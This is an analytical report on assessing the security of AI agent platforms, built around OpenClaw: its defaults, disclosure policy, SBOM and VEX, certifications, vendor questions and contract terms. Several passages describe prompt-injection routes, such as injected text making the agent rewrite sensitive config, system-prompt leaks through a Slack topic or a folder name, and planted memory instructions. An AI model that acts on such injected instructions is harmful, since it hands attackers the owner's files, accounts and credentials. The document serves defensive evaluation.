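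Update instructions should explain how to install a new version, check that it is running and return to the old one if something breaks. They should also warn about changes in security behaviour. OpenClaw version 2026.2.22, released on 23 February, added an automatic updater and a command that previews updates (OpenClaw, 2026). The updater is off by default, so an adopter that doesn't turn it on needs somebody to install updates by hand. The Act will require automatic security updates to be on by default where applicable, with an easy way to switch them off. That rule fits phones better than agents, because an unattended update to an agent could stop a business process overnight.

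Hardening instructions describe how to make an installation safer than its default. The best ones are complete configurations that an engineer can copy, with an explanation of each setting's drawbacks. A guide is poor if it only offers advice such as "follow the principle of least privilege" and leaves readers to work out the settings. OpenClaw's *Security* includes a short configuration that accepts connections only from the same machine, requires a token, and denies the agent its file, automation and command tools. The adopter can then turn tools back on one at a time. An agent with this configuration can do little more than exchange messages, so few people will keep all of it, but it is a much safer starting point than an installation with everything switched on.

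OpenClaw also has a command, `openclaw security audit`, that checks an installation against the maintainers' advice. It can correct a few settings by itself, such as file permissions that let other users of the machine read stored credentials. A command like this is more useful than a written checklist, since an adopter can run it again after every change.

Finally, the vendor should say where it publishes advisories, whether software can read them, whether they cover fixes to hosted services, and when it requests CVE IDs, so that adopters know which feeds to follow. OpenClaw's maintainers use GitHub advisories and release notes, and may publish low-risk findings without a CVE ID. A list of changes is a poor substitute for an advisory. For example, in the release notes for version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) labelled 16 fixes "Security" and gave no CVE or GHSA ID for any of them. Some were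 probably precautions and not fixes for vulnerabilities, but an adopter could not tell which from the notes, or match the fixes with alerts from a scanner.

### SBOM and VEX

An SBOM, the machine-readable list of a product's components, lets an adopter find out quickly whether a newly announced library flaw might affect its agent. The two usual formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. A good SBOM describes one exact release, gives a package URL for each component and includes the components' own dependencies. The Cyber Resilience Act requires only the top-level dependencies, and a list limited to those would leave out many of the libraries an agent runs. A poor SBOM is a PDF, describes an outdated version or omits code the vendor copied from another project.

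Ordinary SBOMs also leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. A hosted model is not a package installed on the adopter's machine, and an MCP server may be run by another company that can update it at any time. The vendor should list these separately and, where it chooses the model, give the exact name and version. CycloneDX has fields for machine-learning models, so the same file can list models alongside packages.

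Scanning an SBOM produces many alerts that turn out not to matter. Vendors can respond to them with VEX, a machine-readable format in which they give each known vulnerability one of four statuses for each product version: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. OpenClaw's CVE-2026-26323 is a good candidate for a VEX statement because the flaw is in a script that only the project's contributors run. The maintainers could publish the following statement, and a scanner that reads VEX could then suppress the alert.

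| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | CVE-2026-26323 |
| Product | `pkg:npm/openclaw@2026.2.12` |
| Status | Not affected |
| Reason | The vulnerable code is not in the product |

A vendor that chooses "not affected" should give a reason, and the standard reasons are not equally reliable for agents. If the reason is that the vulnerable file is not in the package, an outsider can check. Another standard reason, that an attacker cannot control the vulnerable code, is much harder to establish when a model chooses the values that reach the code. Before Microsoft's researchers attacked their hotel-finding agent, a developer might reasonably have said that no outsider could control the search filter. Vendors should use this reason only if the dangerous value never passes through the model.

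VEX also works better for platforms than for frameworks, because a platform's vendor knows which functions its code calls, while a framework's vendor doesn't know what developers will build. A "not affected" statement that is true of the framework's own examples may be false for a customer's agent, so a developer who builds on the framework should publish a separate VEX statement for the finished product. The OpenSSF baseline includes VEX only at its highest level, so an adopter shouldn't treat a missing VEX statement as a sign that a small project is careless.

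### Trust, tools and data

The documentation should name each trust boundary, describe who is on either side and explain what the platform checks there. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* clearly states that anyone who can log in to a gateway, the part of OpenClaw that handles requests, is a trusted operator, and that anyone who can send messages to an agent shares its authority to use tools. A session identifier directs a message to the right conversation but does not prove who sent it. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines.

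A vendor's security documentation should state whether one employee's agent can read another employee's files, so that an adopter can decide whether one installation may serve a whole department. A promise of "enterprise-grade security" does not provide this information.

In July 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers described the supported arrangement as a personal assistant with one trusted operator. By September, they also supported a team whose members trust each other. The default settings matter more for a team, because an agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can, by default, list, read and search the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including their conversations with colleagues. If payroll staff and engineers shared a gateway, an engineer's agent could read conversations about salaries. The trust model describes this access plainly and names the settings that restrict it.

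The documentation should list the default settings separately, with the risk of each one and how to change it. An adopter needs this list to estimate how much work a safe installation will take. Describing the defaults as secure is not enough. The front page of OpenClaw's *Security* documentation calls the defaults "conservative", which is largely true of the rules about who can contact the agent. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels ignore strangers until the owner approves them. The page also mentions exceptions, such as container images that accept connections from other machines.

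It is much less true of what the agent can do once someone has contacted it. According to another page of OpenClaw's documentation, sandboxing is off by default and commands run on the host without anyone's approval. A reader who saw only the front page might conclude that an ordinary installation was safe for company mail. Even if the approved sender is trustworthy, a web page or attachment that the agent reads might contain a prompt injection, and nothing would then stop a harmful command.

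A vendor's documentation should state what each tool can read or change, whether it is enabled by default, and whether a person has to approve its actions. It should also state where the platform stores credentials, whether it encrypts them, which permissions it requests from other services, and how to revoke them, so that the adopter can decide which accounts to connect. Documentation is poor if it tells the user to "connect your Google account" and leaves the permissions to a pop-up window. In February 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* reported that OpenClaw kept access tokens and keys in unencrypted files, so anybody who could read those files could take over the connected accounts. OpenClaw's documentation now has a page about which files hold credentials.

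Sandbox documentation should explain which actions run inside the sandbox, which files and networks they can reach, and what happens if the sandbox is unavailable. The last point is easy to overlook. CrewAI switched to a weaker sandbox when Docker was missing, and OpenClaw's defaults were once more confusing still. Its setting for where commands ran was "sandbox" by default, but the sandbox itself was off by default, so commands ran on the host. SECURITY.md described this as expected. The maintainers later changed the default setting to "auto", and commands now fail if an adopter explicitly chooses "sandbox" when there isn't one. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` shows where commands will run.

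A description of data flows should list every company that receives the user's text and files, including the model's provider and the operators of connected tools. It should state how long each company keeps the data, whether it trains models on them and how a customer can delete them. These details determine which documents an organisation may lawfully let the agent read. Vendors often publish a general privacy policy instead, which may cover their website and their agent in the same paragraph. ETSI EN 304 223, by contrast, calls for users to be told where and how a system will use, access and store their data.

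Logging documentation should list which events the platform records, which details it removes and how long it keeps each record. An investigator will want the text the model received, every tool call with its values, the account used and any human approval. Documentation that mentions "full audit logs" without showing an example entry is poor. Vendors should also disclose which actions the log does not record, as the gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log showed. Because a complete log contains private messages and perhaps passwords, the vendor should explain how to protect it. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to record relevant internal activity where their risk assessment calls for it, and to let users opt out.

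### OpenClaw and prompt injection

A list of exclusions shows researchers which reports the vendor will reject. It is at least as useful to adopters, who will have to deal with the excluded risks themselves. Each entry should cover a specific situation rather than a whole subject such as "AI behaviour", and include the reason for the exclusion and a setting or arrangement that reduces the risk.

The 8 February 2026 version of the OpenClaw policy excluded exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advised against, and prompt injection attacks. A later version also excluded gateways shared by people who distrust each other and attacks that need write access to trusted local files. It still excluded all prompt injection. Read literally, that exclusion applied to an attack that arrived in a stranger's email, escaped the sandbox and took over the machine.

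The maintainers did not apply the exclusion so strictly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24764* describes a flaw, fixed in version 2026.2.3, that could cause OpenClaw to copy a Slack channel's topic into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Anyone able to edit the topic could therefore write text that the model would treat as more trustworthy than an ordinary message. The record lists prompt injection as a documented risk but still treats this added route for it as a vulnerability. On 18 February, GitHub published a second advisory of this kind, with a severity score of 8.6. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) describes how OpenClaw put the name of its current folder into the system prompt without sanitizing it.

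By mid-March, the OpenClaw policy excluded only attacks that use prompt injection alone. An injection that also bypasses a policy, a login or the sandbox is now in scope. The revised policy also tells readers not to trust the model and to assume that injected text can manipulate it.

A May 2026 advisory shows the difference. OpenClaw has a tool that lets an agent change the gateway's configuration, and a guard was supposed to keep the model away from sensitive settings. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, the guard relied on a manually updated list of forbidden settings. The developers added new settings without adding all the sensitive ones to the list, so injected text could make the model change how OpenClaw ran commands or forwarded credentials. The advisory treats this as a breach of the boundary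 between the model and the operator. Under the February wording, the maintainers could have rejected the report as prompt injection.

The narrower exclusion is better for adopters and close to the distinction the CVE Program's AI Working Group drew, but the policy still leaves some issues unresolved.

- A revised version of the policy keeps a line that describes prompt injection as simply "out of scope", a few paragraphs above the more precise wording. A researcher who stopped reading there might not report a serious flaw.
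- The policy lists the approval step for commands among the security boundaries, but elsewhere describes approvals as guardrails against accidents. The likeliest reading is that approvals should stop a manipulated model but do not separate one user from another. The maintainers could say so in a sentence.
- The policy treats the agent's memory files as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them already controls the machine. An agent that saves its own notes can edit them too. An attacker might use an injected email to plant an instruction in memory without ever having access to the machine, and it is unclear whether the maintainers would accept a report about it.

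Whether the exclusion applies also depends on which boundaries the adopter has switched on. If the sandbox is off and commands need no approval, an injected command can read the owner's files without bypassing a boundary. In a sandboxed installation, the same command would have to bypass the sandbox, which would count as a vulnerability. An adopter that keeps the defaults therefore has less protection, and the maintainers will agree to fix fewer of the problems it reports.

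### Published figures for prompt injection

Since no defence stops every injection, a vendor should publish how often attacks succeed. The figure means little without the conditions of the test:

- the exact model and product versions, and the date
- the tools the agent had and the defences that were on
- the source of the attacks, and whether the attackers could adapt them after each failure
- the number of different attacks, the number of attempts at each, and what counted as success

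An adopter can use such results to decide which outside text the agent may read and which actions a person should approve. "Blocks 99% of attacks" is a poor statement because, if 1% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A short run of failed attacks is also weak evidence of security, since it can easily miss an attack that works only occasionally.

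The model version matters because changing the model can change the result even if the agent's code stays the same. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that smaller and older models follow injected instructions more readily, and advise against using them for agents with tools. The warning doesn't include how often injections succeed against particular models, so it doesn't help an adopter choose between two recent ones. Testing every model its users might choose would be expensive for a free project, but a company that sells an agent with one fixed model has much less excuse for not publishing that model's results.

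### What agent vendors disclose

The best survey of these documents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined 30 widely used agent products, including chat assistants, browser agents and business platforms. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each product in public documents and in correspondence with the companies. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. That made 240 entries across the 30 products, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

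| Documentation | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | 18 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions | 10 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection, in consumer products | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

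The four products with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other companies often relied on tests of the underlying model, which cannot reveal flaws in the tools or permissions they added. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Business platforms did worst, with no information in about two thirds of their safety fields, although they are the products organisations are most likely to connect to customer records.

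These figures measure what vendors document, not how secure their products are. Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the agents, and a product may run in an excellent sandbox that its vendor never mentions. Adopters still cannot take account of a sandbox they do not know about. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The survey also leaves out development frameworks. It closed at the end of 2025, before OpenClaw became popular, and some vendors have probably published more since then.

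OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent makes a useful comparison with OpenClaw, because the two vendors are open about different things.

| | OpenClaw | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's commands run | On the adopter's machine, without a sandbox by default | On a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with limited network access |
| Approval by a person | Not required for commands by default | Required for sensitive steps, such as paying for something |
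| Published safety tests | None in the security policy | A system card that covers jailbreaks and misuse, among other subjects |
| Source code | Public | Closed |

OpenAI's customers get more evidence about how the agent behaved in tests, while OpenClaw's adopters can inspect the code and read a detailed account of which reports the maintainers reject. This is partly because OpenAI controls the model, the software and the machine, so it can test the whole system that customers use. OpenClaw's maintainers control only the software. Adopters choose the model and the machine, so two installations may behave quite differently.

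Many business platforms use a third style of documentation, based on compliance certificates. HubSpot, for example, sells software for managing customer relationships and lets customers build agents with it. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot reports that an outside company carried out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) but publishes neither the methods nor the results. It also lists certificates for standards such as SOC 2, under which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over customers' data. A certificate is reasonable evidence that the company manages staff access and backups properly, but it does not show whether an email can make the agent export the customer list.

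### Whether a warning is enough

The CVE rules allow an exception for well-documented defaults, so a vendor that learns of a dangerous default can avoid a CVE ID either by changing it or by documenting it well. Changing it may take weeks and break existing installations, while writing a warning takes an afternoon. Scanners will show the same clean result in both cases, but an adopter who never read the manual is safe only if the vendor changed the default.

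OpenClaw's documents contain some evidence of this incentive. Between July and September 2026, the maintainers' list of findings they close without action grew from eight entries to ten. Both new entries concern features that are on by default. One lets the gateway approve a new device automatically after logging in to it. The maintainers explain that this works only with an exactly matching key on a machine the operator already controls, which is a real argument that the default is safe. The other lets agents access each other's sessions. For this, the maintainers mostly repeat that people who share a gateway must trust each other, though the default would still surprise many teams.

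HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, found in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* that only an instruction in the system prompt kept OpenClaw's agent from opening files outside its workspace. A prompt injection can override such an instruction. OpenClaw's policy describes an optional setting that enforces the limit in code, but an owner who didn't know about it would have had only the instruction for protection.

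One good reply from vendors is that operators need powerful features they can configure. People install OpenClaw because it can run commands and change files. If it asked permission for every command, it would be tiresome to use, and its owner might soon approve everything without reading it. Several of OpenClaw's riskiest settings have names that begin with "dangerously", and the maintainers reject reports that say only that such a setting weakens security. That seems fair, because the operator has to type the word and anyone who reviews the configuration later will see it.

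The second reply is that a clear scope saves maintainers from invalid reports. At the CVE Program's July forum, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that files such as SECURITY.md can give AI tools the context they need to produce fewer false findings. OpenClaw's maintainers, who received hundreds of reports within months, ask each finder to explain why the exclusions don't cover the report, which leaves the maintainers more time for serious ones. But Chris Nims of Capital One told the same forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. If ten researchers report the same documented default, changing it may take less work than rejecting all ten reports.

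Both replies work best when the person who reads the warning also bears the risk. The owner of a spare computer can read that commands run without a sandbox, decide that this is acceptable and risk only their own files. In a company, an engineer might read the warning, but the customers whose records the agent holds and the people who write to its mailbox never see it, so documenting the risk doesn't mean they have consented to it.

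Whether a setting counts as an insecure default can even depend on the adopter. The CWE entry for insecure defaults covers defaults that the vendor intends the installer to change. GCVE's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default* links that entry to 502 vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's maintainers intend individual owners to be able to keep the sandbox off, so the entry hardly applies to those owners. But the maintainers also state that a safe set-up for an enterprise "requires explicit configuration". A company is therefore supposed to change the sandbox setting, so the entry fits rather well in that case.

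OpenClaw's maintainers have often improved defaults as well as writing warnings, so the warnings are not simply a substitute for repairs. Version 2026.2.24 added an audit check that looks for signs of several people sharing an installation and explains the trust model to them. The same release stopped sandbox containers from joining another container's network by default, and shortened the list of folders whose programs OpenClaw trusts automatically. The maintainers still decide what to repair, and they don't need agreement from anyone outside the project.

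The CVE rule requires that the documentation be consistent and the risk widely known, so publishing a warning somewhere is not enough. A vendor has a weak claim to consistency if it calls its defaults conservative on its front page but explains on another page that commands run unchecked. A warning shown during installation is better evidence that users know about a risk than a paragraph in a long manual. A CNA could reasonably ask for such evidence before accepting that a dangerous default is not a vulnerability.

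The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell users about significant risks. It separately requires them to supply products with a secure default configuration, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product. A warning satisfies only the first requirement. The Act does not define a secure default for an agent, and the vendor of a personal assistant could argue that allowing unrestricted commands is secure enough for a single careful owner. Regulators would then have to decide how much weight to give to foreseeable misuse, such as an employee installing the assistant on a work laptop and connecting it to company mail.

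## Judging a platform from its documents and record

A platform's security posture is the overall state of its defences, defaults, maintenance and known flaws as it would be deployed. The same product can therefore have different postures in different organisations. OpenClaw in a sandbox with a test account is much safer than OpenClaw with its default settings and access to company mail.

Compliance, which means meeting a fixed list of requirements, does not guarantee a good security posture. A vendor can comply with every rule on backups and staff access while its agent follows instructions in any email it reads. A low number of known flaws does not prove good posture either, because it may only mean that nobody has looked. Without running the product, an adopter can find out which parts of it outsiders have examined, how the vendor has handled past flaws, and what the vendor will promise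 in writing. Finding out how the agent behaves with the adopter's own tools and data requires hands-on tests.

### Certificates and audit reports

Vendors of business platforms usually offer some of the following as evidence of security.

| Evidence | Who checks | What they check | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | An accountant | The vendor's description of its system and the design of its controls | One date |
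| SOC 2, Type 2 | An accountant | The same, and whether the controls worked | Several months or more |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | How the vendor manages information security | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | How the vendor manages AI | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 | The scheme's owner and a separate auditor | Agents that the vendor selects | A yearly audit, with tests every quarter |
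| AI-CAIQ self-assessment | The vendor | Its own AI controls | Whenever the vendor completes it |

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on the vendor's description of its system, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The report covers controls for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, which Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives as 6 to 18 months. It does not cover an agent that the vendor launched after that period. Adopters should ask for the full report rather than rely on a website badge, because the report describes the accountant's tests and their results.

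An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a company's management of AI, not to any product. UL Solutions, which issues these certificates, states in its *Service Terms* (2026) that certification doesn't guarantee the safety or performance of any AI system, and that it applies only to the scope and point in time that UL assessed. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates are both reasonable evidence that somebody at the vendor is responsible for risks and reviews them regularly, but neither covers how an agent behaves.

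AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It launched with more than 50 controls, including some for prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the process typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's controls, helps the vendor close them and then attacks the agent to test it. An auditor then reviews the evidence. BSI, a British certification company unrelated to the German agency with the same initials, offers the same kind of audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

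AIUC-1 is the most relevant scheme in the table because it is the only one built around attacks on the agent itself, but its independence is more doubtful. In Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a security executive points out that AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares this to credit rating agencies before 2008, which collected fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would have to pay for losses. That is a fair point about harms the insurance covers, but an insurer can also charge more to cover a risky agent. Schellman says it has no conflicts of interest. That may be true of its audits, but AIUC runs the tests, on controls it has just helped to improve.

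The vendor also decides what its AIUC-1 certificate covers, because the framework doesn't define "AI agent". A vendor could get a support chatbot with two tools certified and advertise the certificate beside an agent with 50 tools. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit included. He also advises asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

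The last row of the table is Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It has 320 questions, by the count in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), which correspond to 247 control objectives for AI in the cloud. One question is whether the vendor reviews its audit policies every year. A vendor could truthfully answer yes even if no audit had ever included its agent. The questionnaire also has a section for justifying answers and giving evidence, which an adopter with little time should read first.

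Vendors can publish their answers in the Alliance's STAR registry. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that a Level 1 listing involves no outside audit, even if it carries the "Valid-AI-ted" badge, which means that software has graded the answers. For the Alliance's older cloud questionnaire, SecurityBrief UK reported that an AI system scores each answer and sends the results privately to the vendor, which can improve its answers and resubmit them, up to ten times if it is not an Alliance member. A badge obtained this way is evidence that the answers are well written, but nobody has necessarily checked that they are true. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which builds on an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

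Even the best of this evidence leaves some agent risks unexamined. The auditors have not seen the accounts an adopter will connect or the MCP servers it will add, and the vendor may have changed the model since the audit.

### Questions for the vendor

A good question has an answer the adopter can check. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) lists the documents an auditor should request. Some of the questions below adapt its advice, and the answers are invented.

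| Question | Empty answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did your last audit cover risks specific to agents? | "We are fully certified." | The scope statement, which names the agent and lists what the auditors left out |
| Who last attacked this agent, and what did they achieve? | "We carry out regular red teaming." | A dated report with the model version, the tools, the successful attacks and the repairs |
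| What can the agent do without a person's approval? | "Our customers stay in control." | A list of each agent's role, its permitted actions and the services it can reach |
| How long did your last five security fixes take? | "We patch promptly." | The dates of the report, the fix and the notice for each one |
| What do you do if an update causes a problem? | "We test every update thoroughly." | A rollback plan, and an account of the last time the vendor used it |
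| Did you repeat your security tests when you last changed the model? | "We always use the best models." | Results for the old and new models under the same conditions |

Strong answers from a vendor are often less flattering. A vendor that shares a report of successful attacks has shown that its testers were capable and that it fixed what they found. A report with no successful attacks means little unless the vendor can say how many attacks the testers tried. If a small vendor has no report, "We have not tested this" is a much better answer than a page of reassurance, because the adopter knows what it has to test itself.

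### Measures from the advisory history

Advisories, release notes and code changes are public evidence, and the vendor did not prepare them for a sales meeting. An adopter can calculate five measures from them.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Share fixed | Advisories that list a fixed version, divided by all advisories |
| Time to fix | The median number of days from the private report to the release of the fix |
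| Notice delay | The median number of days from the release of the fix to the advisory |
| Recurrence | Advisories with the most common cause, divided by all advisories |
| Defaults changed | Unsafe defaults that the vendor changed, divided by all those that people reported |

The share of advisories that list a fixed version is the easiest measure to calculate and often the least informative. Costa found a fixed version in 250 of 261 advisories (96%) for the most-affected AI packages and in all 53 for three established web projects. Vendors often wait for a fix before they publish an advisory, so flaws they never repaired may not appear in the records. A high share is therefore normal, but a low one is a warning that the maintainers may have abandoned the project.

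Time to fix is more useful, but the date of the private report is often missing, though coordinators' notes usually include it. CrewAI, for example, learned of its four flaws on 5 January 2026 and stated on 20 May that it had fixed them all, so the repairs took at most 135 days. The calculation has to include reports that are still open. Suppose a vendor fixed three flaws in 5, 10 and 15 days and has left four others open for 200 days. The median for the fixed flaws is 10 days, but the median for all seven is at least 200.

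The notice delay matters because attackers can study a public code change before users know that they need to upgrade. If the vendor never announced a fix, as with the March 2026 fix for Claude Code's sandbox, the delay has no end date and should also count as open. The delay is negative if the notice comes before the fix. For example, CrewAI's users could read about its flaws up to 51 days before a complete fix existed.

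Recurring vulnerabilities can show whether a vendor repairs causes or only individual cases. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw made the same mistake, identifying people by names they could change, in 15 chat connections. Each connection had its own code for checking senders, so correcting one did not fix the other 14. A single shared check would be a better repair, and an adopter can look for one in the code changes. CWE labels are only a rough guide to recurrence, since one cause can appear under several labels.

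Counting advisories one at a time can also miss flaws that are more dangerous in combination. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three OpenClaw flaws, each rated Moderate or High, that together let an attacker go from a tool call to running code on the host without logging in. An adopter who read only the Critical advisories would have missed all three.

For the last measure, the adopter has to compare old and new versions of the documentation. A new warning about an old default doesn't count as a change. The result is unreliable for vendors that privately reject reports about defaults, because an outsider can't count those reports.

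### Two invented platforms

Suppose an adopter is choosing between two self-hosted platforms, Heron and Lark, that do roughly the same things. Their records for the past year are as follows.

| | Heron | Lark |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 120 | 2 |
| Share fixed | 118 of 120 (98%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Time to fix | 6 days | Unknown |
| Notice delay | 1 day | 60 days |
| Recurrence | 42 of 120 (35%), missing permission checks | No repeated cause |
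| Defaults changed | 3 of 4 | No public reports |
| Private channel for reports | Yes | No |

The first two rows favor Lark, which has fewer advisories and a higher share fixed, but they don't show which product has fewer flaws. The number of advisories is the number of flaws in a product multiplied by the fraction that people have found and published. Lark's two advisories could be all of its flaws or 2% of 100. The missing reporting channel makes a low fraction more likely, because a researcher who finds a flaw has nowhere obvious to send it. Heron's 120 advisories could likewise be most of its flaws or a small part of them.

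Lark's 100% fix rate is also weak evidence, because it rests on only two flaws. A vendor with a 50% chance of fixing each flaw would have a 25% chance of fixing both, but almost no chance of matching Heron's 118 out of 120. Heron's figure is therefore better evidence of reliable maintenance, although its maintainers may not have published every flaw they left unfixed.

The records show that Heron's maintainers accept reports, repair most flaws within about a week and tell users almost at once. They also keep forgetting permission checks, so an adopter should expect more flaws of that kind and limit who can reach the server. If most of Heron's advisories came from one audit, as many of PraisonAI's probably did, it could have far fewer next year.

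Fast repairs help only adopters that install them. At 120 advisories a year, both Heron's users and attackers learn of a new flaw about every three days. An organisation that upgrades every week would accumulate two or three published flaws between upgrades, while one that upgrades every three months would accumulate about 30.

For an organisation that can upgrade weekly, Heron is the better candidate for hands-on tests. The table can't show that Heron has fewer flaws than Lark, which may be a small, careful product with few tools. Lark's vendor could strengthen its case within a few weeks by opening a reporting channel, explaining the 60-day delay and paying for an independent test. An organisation that can upgrade only every three months shouldn't choose either platform on this evidence, unless it can keep the agent away from text written by strangers and from valuable accounts.

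### Official advice on adopting agents

Governments and security bodies have also published general advice on agents. The most direct is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which six national cyber agencies issued in May 2026. The agencies ask organisations to consider first whether a simpler solution would do, or whether they could drop the task altogether. They advise buyers to use the US standards for SBOMs when procuring an agent, check that outside components come from trusted sources, and allow only approved tools in approved versions. They then recommend introducing agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks, and regularly running penetration tests that target the agents' behaviour.

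In one of their examples, a company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can handle purchasing. An attacker takes over a minor outside tool connected to the agent and through it gains the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. A buyer who had examined only the platform's own advisories and certificates could easily have overlooked that tool.

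NIST has promised more detailed guidance. Many organisations already use its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. Progress has been slow. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an outline for predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applications. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists both agent overlays only as proposed use cases. The project changed its name in October, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now, a buyer can apply the ordinary catalogue, and should be suspicious of a vendor that advertises conformity with NIST's agent overlays.

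The third source is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. It is separate from OWASP's older list for language-model applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first four risks as attackers changing an agent's goal, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identities and permissions, and compromised components. The list includes mitigations, but it is advice for people who build and secure agents, not a standard that a product can pass. A buyer can turn each risk into a question about the vendor's defences, and a vendor that says only that it follows the OWASP Top 10 has not answered it.

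The sources agree that agents should have narrow permissions but disagree on how far to trust an agent that has them. The six agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. An agent that sorts a clinic's incoming mail and can only move messages between folders has so little autonomy that it could satisfy OWASP's principle, but it fails the agencies' test because the messages contain medical details.

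The agencies' rule is the safer default because it doesn't depend on the vendor's defences working. But it would exclude many of the uses companies buy agents for, and the agencies seem to expect exceptions. They recommend human approval for "high stakes actions", which an agent limited to low-risk tasks should never take. They also advise caution until security practices and standards mature. An organisation that goes beyond the rule should at least record why the task needs an agent and which limits will hold if an injection succeeds.

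The agencies and Schellman also disagree about the value of tests. The agencies warn that the results of existing agent evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, so that reliable validation is "nearly impossible". Schellman presents AIUC-1's tests and audit as credible proof for customers, regulators and boards. The agencies have less to gain from their position, and the difficulty of reproducing prompt injections supports it. A test can still reveal that an agent is unsafe, so poor results matter to a buyer. Good results justify less confidence, particularly if they are several months old or came from a different model.

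Schellman also argues that organisations need a framework designed for agents, because older frameworks were not designed for them. The agencies and NIST prefer to extend the frameworks organisations already have. For a buyer, this disagreement mainly affects which checks to do first. Many recorded flaws in agent software are missing logins and permission checks, which ordinary security reviews already cover, so it makes sense to start with those reviews and add the questions about injection and autonomy afterwards.

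### Contract terms

An adopter that pays for a platform can supplement its certificates and advisories, which describe the past, with promises about the future. The most important promises cover notification, patch times and the right to test. The time limits below are examples, not industry standards.

A vendor should have to report any flaw that may have exposed data or damaged logs, even if the flaw has no CVE ID. It might have 72 hours to report the dates affected, the data and accounts involved, and what the customer should do. The deadline should run from when the vendor becomes aware of the problem, as it does under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If it runs only from when the vendor "confirms" the problem, a slow investigation can postpone the notice indefinitely.

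Vendors should also tell customers about important changes before making them, especially a new model or a new company that will receive the customer's data. UL Solutions requires the companies it certifies to report changes that could affect their certificate before deploying them, including changes to models and major outside providers. Certified vendors therefore already have to track these changes, so telling customers should be little extra work, even for vendors that change their products often.

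Patch deadlines need a definition of severity that both sides accept. Three organisations gave one OpenClaw flaw scores from 7.5 to 9.8, so a vendor that scores its own flaws can sometimes choose its own deadline. Basing the deadline on facts about the flaw is simpler. For example, the vendor could have seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using, or that lets someone run code without logging in, and 30 days for any other flaw that exposes customer data. The vendor meets the deadline for a self-hosted product by releasing the fix, and for a hosted one by having the fix running on every customer's system.

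A vendor can promise that within seven days it will close a particular route to harm, such as a tool that sends files to any address, or switch off the tool until it has a better solution. The buyer should ask for that promise in the contract, along with a written account of the remaining risk, because no vendor can honestly promise to fix prompt injection itself that quickly.

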